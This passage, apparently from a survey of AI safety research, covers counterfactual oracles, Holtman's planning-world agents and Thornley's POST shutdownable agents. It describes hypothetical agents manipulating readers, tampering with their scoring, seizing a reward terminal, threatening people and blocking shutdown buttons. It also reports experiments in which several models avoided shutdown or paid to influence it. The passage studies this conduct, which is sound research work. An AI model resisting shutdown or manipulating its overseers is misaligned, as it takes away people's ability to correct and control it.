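So E is the event X, the worlds where people read the answer are the constant worlds, and C is 0. The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because its reward is 0 whatever people do after reading it, and if E happens, nobody reads it.

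Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit next year, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let I_E be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives such a rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

With g(o) = o², the score is 2Fo − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². If the answer can't affect F, the oracle can raise its score only by reducing its squared error.

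The expected reward is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]. As long as the oracle can't affect E, P(E) is the same for every answer. Nobody reads the answer when E happens, so the answer can't affect F in those worlds, and E[F | E, o] = E[F | E]. With the quadratic rule, the oracle therefore maximises

2o E[F | E] − o²,

which is highest at o = E[F | E]. The oracle reports what it expects F to be if nobody reads its report.

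One erasure event can cover many questions, with the scores added together. If g is increasing as well as convex, the oracle can also name the most likely outcome and its probability. For an outcome with probability q, the best report is q, which gives an expected score of g(q), so the oracle does best by naming the outcome with the highest q.

### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of its former value plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received the identity of one company at a time and learned only from erased episodes.

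The table gives some examples. Its last column contains the prediction p that would come true if published. If f is the profit when nobody reads the prediction, then p = 0.7f + 0.6p, so p = 1.75f.

| Profit if nobody reads the prediction | Trained oracle's prediction | Profit after publication | Prediction that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 17.5 |
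| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network's squared error went to zero on erased episodes but not on episodes where people read the prediction. On those episodes, publication raises each profit to 1.3 times the prediction, so the error settles at 0.3(26 − i). If every company comes up equally often, the average of (26 − i)² is 212.5, and the mean squared error settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19. More training would not reduce it, because the network already gives the answer that maximises its reward.

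The experiment demonstrates this gap but provides little evidence about manipulation. The network could output only a number, and it never received feedback from episodes in which people read its answer, so it could not learn to manipulate them.

Whether the gap matters depends on why people are asking. An investor who wants to know next year's actual profit gets the wrong number. But Holtman notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can act on to stop them from coming true. If an oracle predicts that a flood will kill 1,000 people and the town evacuates, the prediction is useful even though it turns out to be false.

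Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, a "low-bandwidth oracle", chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read its answer before the reward arrives, so its utility is not constant across the worlds where the answer is read. If it has to name the stock that will rise most, it may do best by naming one that will rise because of its answer.

### Conditions on the erasure event

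The derivation fails if the oracle can influence E, because its incentive to do so then depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the oracle expects F to be 10, with a variance of 4. Under the rule 2Fo − o², its best expected score after an erasure is 100, compared with 0 if people read the answer, so it gains by making an erasure more likely. Under the rule −(F − o)², its best expected score after an erasure is −4, so it gains by making an erasure less likely. If the oracle cannot influence E, its best answer is 10 under both rules.

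The event E must be beyond the oracle's influence and also unrelated to F, except through people's failure to read the answer. Suppose somebody asks in winter for the electricity demand on a particular summer day. Demand will be 150 if the day is hot, which has a 10% chance, and 100 otherwise, so the average is 105. The erasure hardware, which acts on the day itself, tends to overheat. It erases the answer with probability 10% if the day is hot and 1% if it isn't. Given an erasure, the probability of a hot day is about 53%, so the oracle's answer is about 126. The oracle has conditioned correctly, but the answer is misleading because an erasure is evidence of heat.

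The scoring system also needs to find out the true value after an erasure. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer.

If the first oracle's answer is erased, people might ask a second oracle the same question, which would defeat the design. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. If the first oracle expects people to consult the second, its answer E[F | E₁] describes a world in which they probably read the second oracle's answer. They want E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected value of F if they read neither answer.

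In the example of the company that would make a profit of 6, suppose each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure and nobody asks a third. The second oracle predicts 6, which usually raises the profit to 7.8, so the first oracle predicts about 7.8 instead of 6. If people always turned to another oracle after an erasure, without limit, every oracle would predict 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the erasures were supposed to prevent. More generally, several oracles whose choices are correlated may together bring about a self-fulfilling answer that none could bring about alone.

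### Training on randomly chosen episodes

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the design amounts to ordinary supervised learning, in which a program compares a network's output with a correct answer, called a label, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. An erasure means that the current episode was selected for training. The discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* separates these training episodes from "use" episodes, in which people read the output and no learning takes place.

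According to Wei Dai, three features of the arrangement are essential: the label must not depend on the oracle's output, the oracle must keep learning after deployment so that it can adjust to new conditions, and training episodes must be chosen at random. This is the counterfactual oversight described in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where people choose which cases to label only after the system has handled them.

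On this view, the training program leaves the network unchanged after episodes in which people read the answer, so nobody has to write a utility function that is constant in those cases. But a network that performs well in training may not have the aim its designers intended, and the discussion of Dai's post focused on this problem.

Alex Turner objected that an oracle might find a way to tamper with the physical machine that computes the score. If the designers merely made tampering difficult, they would still be running a system that was looking for ways to hurt them. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, does not optimise for tampering, and that a network that gave itself a perfect score would only stop changing.

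Wei Dai distinguishes two aims the network could acquire. It could try to reduce the true distance between its output and the label, or to reduce the number the scoring machine reports. Both aims produce the same behaviour in every training episode without tampering, so the designers can't tell from that behaviour which aim the network has. Even a network with the first aim might try to reduce the distance by changing the label. The designers need what Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that reduces the distance while treating the label as beyond its influence, even if it isn't.

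A network might also optimise for results in later episodes. This would defeat the purpose of the design, because what people do after reading today's answer can affect tomorrow's questions and scores, so utility would no longer be constant across the worlds where they read it. One participant described a training method that would produce such networks by replacing the whole network with a random one after every failure and leaving it unchanged after every success. The networks that last longest are those that succeed in episode after episode, including any that use one episode to make later ones easier.

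The participant later agreed that gradient descent does not work this way, since it reduces the error in the current episode even if that increases the error in future ones. Evan Hubinger thought that networks with longer-term aims might appear anyway if they were simpler than the alternatives. Dai doubted this would happen with the kind of oracle under discussion, but he thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as "both safe and useful". He also worried that an oracle might predict that a hostile agent would gain control of its labels, and give answers that helped that agent.

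### Two copies of the world

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents oracles as diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. In ordinary supervised learning, no arrow runs from the answer to the label. But if traders act on a stock prediction before anybody records the label, the diagram has that arrow, and the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. It might predict that a stock will be worthless within a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then gets full reward for its accuracy.

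A twin network can represent the counterfactual oracle in a diagram with two copies of the world that share the same background conditions. People read the answer and react to it in one copy, the actual world, while nobody reads it in the other. The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the world where nobody reads it. No chain of arrows therefore leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

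The twin network stipulates that nobody reads the answer, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke condition on the answer really being erased. The two methods agree if erasures are random and change nothing except whether people read the answer. They disagree in the overheating hardware example, where the twin network gives the correct demand of 105 rather than 126, because removing the readers from the diagram doesn't change the weather. But if people did read the answer, nobody can observe the world in which they didn't. Real erasures make it possible to score the oracle, because they occasionally prevent anyone from reading the answer in the actual world.

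### Planning in a stipulated world

Holtman extends stipulation from oracles to agents that act. He draws one diagram of the "learning world", the real environment where the agent acts and records what it observes. The agent learns from this record to predict how the environment responds to its actions. A second diagram shows the "planning world", a model built from these predictions. The designers can delete or redirect arrows in this diagram. At every step, the agent finds the best policy for the planning world and takes that policy's action in the learning world.

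Holtman makes an emergency stop button by giving the agent a planning world in which people can press the button but the agent keeps working. The agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent them from pressing it. In the real world, pressing the button stops the agent. The AI that expected people to shut it down chose a hasty job over a more valuable careful one. Holtman's agent would start the careful job, although it would probably be stopped before finishing.

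Stipulating that the shutdown button does nothing removes one problem with compensating terms. Soares and colleagues described an agent with such terms that gained by building an arm to press its shutdown button whenever a coin landed tails. In Holtman's planning world, pressing the button changes nothing, so the coin still lands tails in half the worlds and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

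But the agent would still make a ruinous bet, like the agent that staked everything on its shutdown signal being blocked. In the planning world it always keeps running after a button press, so it would press the button and bet all its assets on continuing to run. In the real world it stops and loses everything.

Holtman also describes an agent with a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. Suppose it can spend a step either making ten paperclips, for a reward of 10, or entering a new function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the next step. An ordinary planner would seize the terminal, even if this meant fighting its operators with only a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's planning world, the function currently in the terminal determines the rewards in all future steps, so entering a new one gains nothing and the agent makes paperclips. At the next step it reads the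 terminal again, and if people have changed the function, it plans by the new one.

This agent behaves exactly like one that Holtman built earlier with a compensating term, but he finds the diagrams much easier to interpret. The agent is indifferent to anything its actions affect if no chain of arrows in the diagram runs from its decisions through that thing to its utility.

The guarantee covers only what the designers have disconnected. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. It might also threaten people into helping with paperclip production, and block the stop button first to make the threat more effective. If it builds other machines, it has no reason to give them stop buttons.

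The people in the planning world can also cause problems because their terminal doesn't work. In simulations of a similar agent, people ended up physically attacking it. The real agent then plans for attacks that people with a working terminal would have no reason to make. This resembles Christiano's objection that an agent conditioning on a button's failure will plan for the panic that follows. Designers who specify a model can at least edit it, for instance by giving the modelled people powerful weapons to discourage the agent from starting a fight, but Holtman warns that this could make the agent with a terminal more dangerous.

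### An oracle without real erasures

Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle erases answers only in its planning world, where people always see a blank screen. In the real world, people can read every answer, so the learning system has to predict how they would react to a blank screen without ever having observed such a reaction.

This could go wrong in the example of the 26 companies. Suppose the system learns from published predictions that a company's profit is 4.2 plus 60% of the prediction. If it treats a blank screen as a prediction of zero, it expects a profit of 4.2, but the profit would be 6 if nothing were published. The system can't detect this error from published predictions alone.

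Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing observations. He suggests that a more sophisticated system could learn from times when people asked about something else, because the answer they read told them nothing about the present question.

### Rewards based on what would have happened

Armstrong and O'Rourke's two methods for the wristband robot also differ in whether they stipulate a model or use real events. The policy counterfactual replaces a riggable event X with the event Y that X would have happened under a default policy π₀. If h is what the robot has observed so far, the probability of Y is

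P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) P(X | s, π₀), with the sum taken over all initial states s.

The robot's actions can reveal the initial state but can't change it, so the robot can't influence Y. The default policy need not be good. If the robot asked every customer for ID and served drinks at random, it would earn an average of −1 per customer. But this policy would give wristbands to all the adults and none of the minors, which makes it a useful standard for judging whom the robot should serve.

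Real wristbands then matter only as evidence of age. If a manager took away a drunk adult's wristband, the robot would still gain by serving that customer, because the customer would have received a wristband under the default policy. The method is therefore unsuitable for a button or signal meant to control the agent.

The causal counterfactual keeps this control. It uses two events, Y₁ and Y₀, that the agent can't influence. Y₁ happens only if X is bound to happen whatever the agent does, and Y₀ happens only if X is bound not to happen. The agent receives reward R₁ if Y₁ happens, R₀ if Y₀ happens, and 0 otherwise.

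For example, let X be the pressing of a button that should switch the agent from R₀ to R₁. On one day in a hundred, chosen at random, an inspector guards the button and either presses it (Y₁) or makes sure that nobody does (Y₀). When the agent sees that somebody has pressed the button, it can rule out Y₀, so it pursues R₁ in case the inspector pressed it. People can therefore control the agent every day, although its reward varies only on the inspector's days.

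For this to work, the agent must never be sure the inspector is absent. If it were sure, its reward would be constant. The inspector's decision must also be independent of the rewards at stake. If the inspector pressed the button only when R₁ was easy to earn, the agent would plan as if R₁ were always easy to earn.

### Answers that people will read

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read a counterfactual answer knows its premise is false. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 40%, so a counterfactual oracle would say 40%. But announcing this would discourage people and lower the chance to about 31%.

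Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that prediction true. An oracle that looked for such a prediction would have to choose among the three, and its choice would influence whether the startup succeeded. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice.

In simple cases the set is a range. Suppose that a higher announcement never lowers the chance of success, and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single value within it. The range then runs from the value if the oracle gives no answer to the value that repeated announcements would approach. Starting from 40%, repeated announcements would lower the chance of success to 31%, then 23% and eventually 10%, so the oracle reports 10% to 40%. For the company that would make a profit of 6, the range is 6 to 10.5. These ranges remain correct after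 people read them, but they may be too wide to be much use. The founder also never learns that 90% was possible.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to remove the predictor's stake in the world without any erasures. Its predictor would train on a fixed dataset and never be rewarded or selected for what happens after people use its predictions. It could still predict the effects of publishing a forecast, because it would treat the published forecast as set from outside. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software would choose between them by written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig offers his rule as one such criterion.

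Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They bound the probability of getting such a predictor by the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but have not measured either.

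Nobody appears to have published a test of a counterfactual oracle or counterfactual planner on a large trained system in 2025 or 2026. Heitzig's results are mathematical, and Bengio and colleagues leave experiments to future work. A useful experiment would need a system that can influence its readers. Researchers could then compare its answers after training on episodes where the answers were erased unread with its answers after training on episodes where people read them.

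## Preferences within classes of worlds but not between them

An agent whose utility is constant on tails can still prefer a world in one class to a world in the other. The firm with the flat fee prefers heads with a profit of 10 to tails with a fee of 5, so it tampers with the coin if it can. To remove this incentive, designers could build an agent that cares what happens within each class but has no preference between worlds in different classes. Such a firm would prefer a profit of 10 to 8 on heads, and a fee of 12 to 6 on tails, but it would have no preference between a profit of 10 on heads and a fee of 5 on tails.

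An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose the firm can choose between heads with a profit of 10 and tails with a fee of 12, and it picks at random. To find out why, we can raise the profit on heads to 11. If the firm was indifferent, meaning that it valued the two options equally, it will now pick heads every time. If it still picks at random, it has a "preferential gap" between the options.

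*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference and lack of preference by how an agent would behave. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. An agent that lacks a preference is indifferent if every improvement or worsening of either option would create one, and has a preferential gap if some improvement or worsening would not.

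An agent with a preferential gap has incomplete preferences, which no single utility function can represent. If heads with a profit of 10 had the same utility as tails with a fee of 12, heads with a profit of 11 would have a higher utility than both, and the firm would always choose it.

### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley's interest in preferential gaps comes from a theorem he published in 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. If the agent prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed to what it expects to get with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the pressing. The theorem rests on six principles:

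- Menu-independence: the agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options it has.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Monotonicity: a higher chance of the better of two results is better.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between results that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
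- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and uses the predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent does not care which of the three actions it took, only what follows.

By backward induction, the agent treats its three actions as lotteries between the same two results, continuing to run and shutting down. By monotonicity, it picks the action with the highest chance of the result it prefers. Agents that follow the six principles therefore have an incentive to influence the button, even if they do not maximise expected utility.

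The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between the two results. But Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between running and shutting down, it must be exactly indifferent, and any small change in its prospects, such as a new customer, would give it a preference. A preferential gap can survive such changes.

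### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley calls everything that happens up to an agent's shutdown a "trajectory", and the time until shutdown its length. He proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. So each possible shutdown time defines a class of worlds, and the agent ranks worlds within each class but not across classes.

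If a POST-agent were certain that resisting shutdown would lead to a long trajectory and allowing it would lead to a short one, it would choose between them at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never faces such a choice, because it is never certain when shutdown will come. If it gave some shutdown time a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might bet everything it had that shutdown wouldn't come then. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same set of trajectory lengths, with different probabilities.

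Thornley then extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. A POST-agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. He derives this from POST and three conditions he expects competent agents to meet, one of which rules out cyclic preferences.

Thornley then adds the condition that an agent lacking a preference between several results prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Suppose an ice cream shop lets a customer spin a wheel to decide the flavour of a free ice cream, and she has no preference between the flavours on it. For a dollar, the seller will make one flavour more likely. Thornley argues that she should always refuse, whether she is indifferent between the flavours or has preferential gaps between them. If she preferred one, it would be strange for her to spin the wheel on days when she could simply choose.

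A POST-agent lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it won't give up anything it values to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this Neutrality. If two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths, and one is better given some length and at least as good given every other length, a neutral agent always chooses that one. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip.

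| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A neutral agent allows shutdown because allowing it leads to more paperclips whether shutdown is early or late, whereas an agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown.

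### Neutrality+

Neutrality does not determine which action to choose when one is better for an early shutdown and another is better for a late one. For example, suppose an agent that earns money for its user can either earn 1 dollar today or invest and earn 3 dollars tomorrow if it is still running. Taking the dollar today is better if shutdown is early, because investing would then earn nothing, but investing is better if shutdown is late.

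To settle such cases, Thornley fixes how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another. Trainers can do this by making the agent indifferent between two lotteries. One gives a 50% chance of an early shutdown with 1 dollar and a 50% chance of a late shutdown with nothing. The other gives the dollar with the late shutdown instead. The agent has to choose between them at random, but stop randomizing and choose one as soon as somebody improves it. A dollar then counts equally at both lengths.

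Suppose we replace investing with a slightly worse lottery, in which the two lengths are equally likely and the agent earns 0 early and 2.80 late. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers investing to this lottery. Moving 1.20 from the late case to the early case makes no difference to the agent, which now earns 1.20 early and 1.60 late. The adjusted lottery is better than exploiting at both lengths, so the agent prefers it to exploiting. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting. Thornley's general proof repeats such adjustments until one lottery is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some.

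The result is a condition he calls Neutrality+. Let V_l(a) be the expected utility of action a given that shutdown comes at time l. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(l | a) V_l(a),

whereas an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ V_l(a),

with both sums taken over all lengths that have positive probability. The agent may know exactly how its actions affect the probabilities, but it leaves them out of its calculation. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

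### What the agent will pay for

Suppose an AI runs a workshop and shutdown may come tonight or in a week. It has four possible actions.

| Action | Chance of running all week | Profit if shutdown comes tonight | Profit if it comes in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Block the button | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Start a long project | 0.1 | 1 | 12 |
| Finish today's orders first | 0.1 | 6 | 9 |

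The next table shows how four agents value these actions. The constant-utility agent has a utility of 2 whenever shutdown comes tonight. The compensated agent's utility function includes a term that removes any gain from changing the chance of shutdown.

| Action | Expected profit | Constant utility | Compensated utility | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10 | 12 |
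| Block the button | 8.2 | 8.3 | 9 | 10 |
| Start a long project | 2.1 | 3.0 | 12 | 13 |
| Finish today's orders first | 6.3 | 2.7 | 9 | 15 |

The agent that maximises expected profit and the constant-utility agent both block the button. The constant-utility agent would do so even if this cut its profit over the week to 3.2. The compensated agent starts the long project, although shutdown will probably come tonight. Only the agent that satisfies Neutrality+ finishes today's orders, because it gives up 1 if shutdown comes late to gain 4 if it comes early. It accepts losses at one length for gains at another, but gives up nothing to make either length more likely. Thornley counts this as an advantage over the proposals of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents act as if shutdown will never come and so have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown.

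If blocking the button took no resources, the agent would have no preference between blocking it and carrying on as usual. The proposal therefore depends on resistance using resources that the agent could put towards its goals. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power.

Neutrality+ does not require the agent to treat both lengths as equally likely. If trainers made a dollar of profit tonight count nine times as much as a dollar over the week, the agent would rank the three actions that leave the button alone by their expected profit, and it would still refuse to block the button.

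The agent also won't give up money to avoid shutdown, even when its users would want it to. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 dollar by working or 2 by stealing, and earns another 100 if it is still running the next day. It has a 99% chance of running the next day if it works, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is still running the next day, so it steals, which lowers the user's expected balance from 100 dollars to 3. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. A neutral agent also still avoids some dangers. A neutral robot would wait for a gap in the traffic, because an accident is not a shutdown and lowers its utility for a given length of time running.

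### Ways around neutrality

Compensated agents could gain by causing shutdown after bad news. Agents that satisfy Neutrality+ have a similar incentive, because they care about the average result at each length and can improve that average by choosing which worlds have that length.

Suppose an agent has 2 dollars and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns nothing more and shutdown is late. If it lands tails, shutdown is early with probability 0.8, and otherwise shutdown is late and the agent earns another 3 dollars. The agent could build a robot that resists shutdown after tails, lowering the probability of early shutdown in that case to 0.2. With or without the robot, the agent has 2 dollars if shutdown is early, but the robot raises the average amount it has if shutdown is late from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars. If a dollar counts equally whether shutdown is early or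 late, the agent will pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

Thornley admits this flaw but expects it to cause little trouble. The agent has to commit before the toss, because after tails it would no longer pay to resist. It would not build the robot if doing so cost 1 dollar. It would also choose the cheapest way to build one. That probably wouldn't include hiding the work from people, so they could shut it down.

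Shutdown time can also be evidence of the agent's abilities. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips by the late shutdown instead of 2. Resisting then leads to a worse outcome if shutdown is early but a better one if it is late, and under Neutrality+ the agent resists if paperclips count equally in both cases. Thornley answers that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist very little and would almost certainly fail.

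An agent may also resist by accident, for example by building a factory on top of its only shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut it down. It could also build other machines that resist, though he expects agents to copy themselves, since copying is easy and gives the copies the same neutrality. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee this, because a POST-agent would build other agents if doing so seemed worthwhile at every trajectory length.

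### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents with a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to tell the repetitions apart. On repetition i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer one four times in a row. On the fifth repetition, a perfect score earns a reward of 0.81 for the longer length and about 1.23 for the shorter one. Since the agent can't tell which repetition it is on, it does best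 by choosing between the lengths at random and then getting the best possible score for the length it chose.

In these first experiments, simple agents collected coins on a grid and could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The agents learned to choose at random between earlier and later shutdown, and to collect coins effectively. Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). In October 2026 they corrected their results after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the effects in language models. They repeated the language-model experiments with larger models, put the options in random order, and let the models reason before answering.

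The researchers trained each neural network on grids for 100 million steps, using one of two standard algorithms, PPO or A2C, and then tested it on new grids. Neutrality was 0 if the agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose each of two lengths half the time. Choosing one length 79% of the time would give about 0.74. Usefulness was the agent's average score as a fraction of the best possible score for the length it had chosen.

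| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers. The agents with the ordinary reward were more useful on the training grids, so they may have memorised those grids. The DReST agents' random choices may have prevented them from doing the same.

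The language models answered 2,048 training questions about tasks such as analysing a dataset. Each question offered an earlier and a later shutdown and, in most cases, better and worse work at each. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, models trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. A perfectly random model would have scored about 0.90, because the researchers drew only eight answers to each question. Usefulness was at least 0.99 in every case.

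The training questions had no uncertainty about when shutdown would come. A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence the probabilities of early and late shutdown. In one question, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9. By writing a script, it could cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its scores would fall to 1 and 7. Writing the script would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but Neutrality requires it to refuse. A follow-up test used questions where the expected gain was small. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

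| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST reduced payments in every model, but all four still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test, whereas a neutral agent would never have paid. Training that merely made answers more random would also push high percentages towards 50%, but it could not push them below 50%, as happened with Qwen and Granite when the gains were small. The DReST models also took the action in at least 95% of answers when it improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other. However, the researchers could not test the randomness explanation directly, because they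 found no other way to make a model equally random.

The models only answered questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results show little about how an agent would treat a real one. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents on more complex tasks.

### Does anyone need such an agent?

Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but has the opposite preference once somebody tells it to stop, and so drops the food. Thornley's agent is like the dog before the command, since it chooses what to do with the button before anybody has asked it to shut down.

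Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so the agent may now prefer to shut down. An agent that wants to respect people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button, which violates the last of Thornley's six principles. Thornley argues that aversion to tampering is hard to train. Thorstad replies that trainers would need to add this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and the theorem does not show that it would be.

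The disagreement is largely about what future agents will value. An agent might learn from a shutdown request that people will die if it continues, but this gives it no reason to stop if it cares only about paperclips. POST is meant as a safeguard for this case, in which training has given the agent the wrong goals. How good a safeguard it is depends on whether POST is easier to train reliably than good goals are. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

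Experiments on current models don't settle the matter. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. He adds that none of the tasks could have led to serious harm.

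His other objection concerns a drawback of POST. He compares a neutral agent to somebody who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which paying ten dollars to protect a car makes a smashed windscreen less likely. The owner should pay because she prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, even after paying. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it does not make the same mistake.

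This defends the agent's rationality, but the agent's users may still want the longer trajectory. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent keeps choosing at random no matter how many coins it could collect by delaying shutdown. If the short trajectory yields 1 coin and the long one 101, it collects 51 on average instead of 101. Thornley expects real agents to face uncertain shutdown times, so they would follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing at random. But they would still refuse to spend a coin to make the longer trajectory more likely. Users can avoid some of this loss by deciding how long the agent runs. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and thinks they may not be worth accepting if dangerous resistance to shutdown is unlikely.

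### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

Benavoli and colleagues consider Thornley's theorems a puzzle without a definitive solution. They first assume that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, so the two utilities add up. A useful agent that serves these preferences can't be shut down reliably, because a valuable enough task outweighs the instruction to shut down. Their solution is to let the value of shutting down depend on what the person has said and to give her instruction lexical priority, so no benefit from the task can outweigh it. This solution does not use preferential gaps between lengths.

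This produces the right choice when the agent knows whether an action obeys the instruction, but choosing is harder when the agent is uncertain. If it ranks lotteries first by the probability that it obeys and only then by the task, it will give up the whole task to raise that probability by one in a trillion. It might spend all its resources checking its own off-switch, much as the paperclip AI kept recounting its paperclips.

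In their argument, it is the human who has incomplete preferences. People who help to train language models usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when they can't compare the two. Such a person may choose differently on different days, and a system that assumes her preferences are complete will treat her as partly irrational. In their model, an agent that doubts a person's rationality has less reason to leave decisions to her.

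### Two subagents

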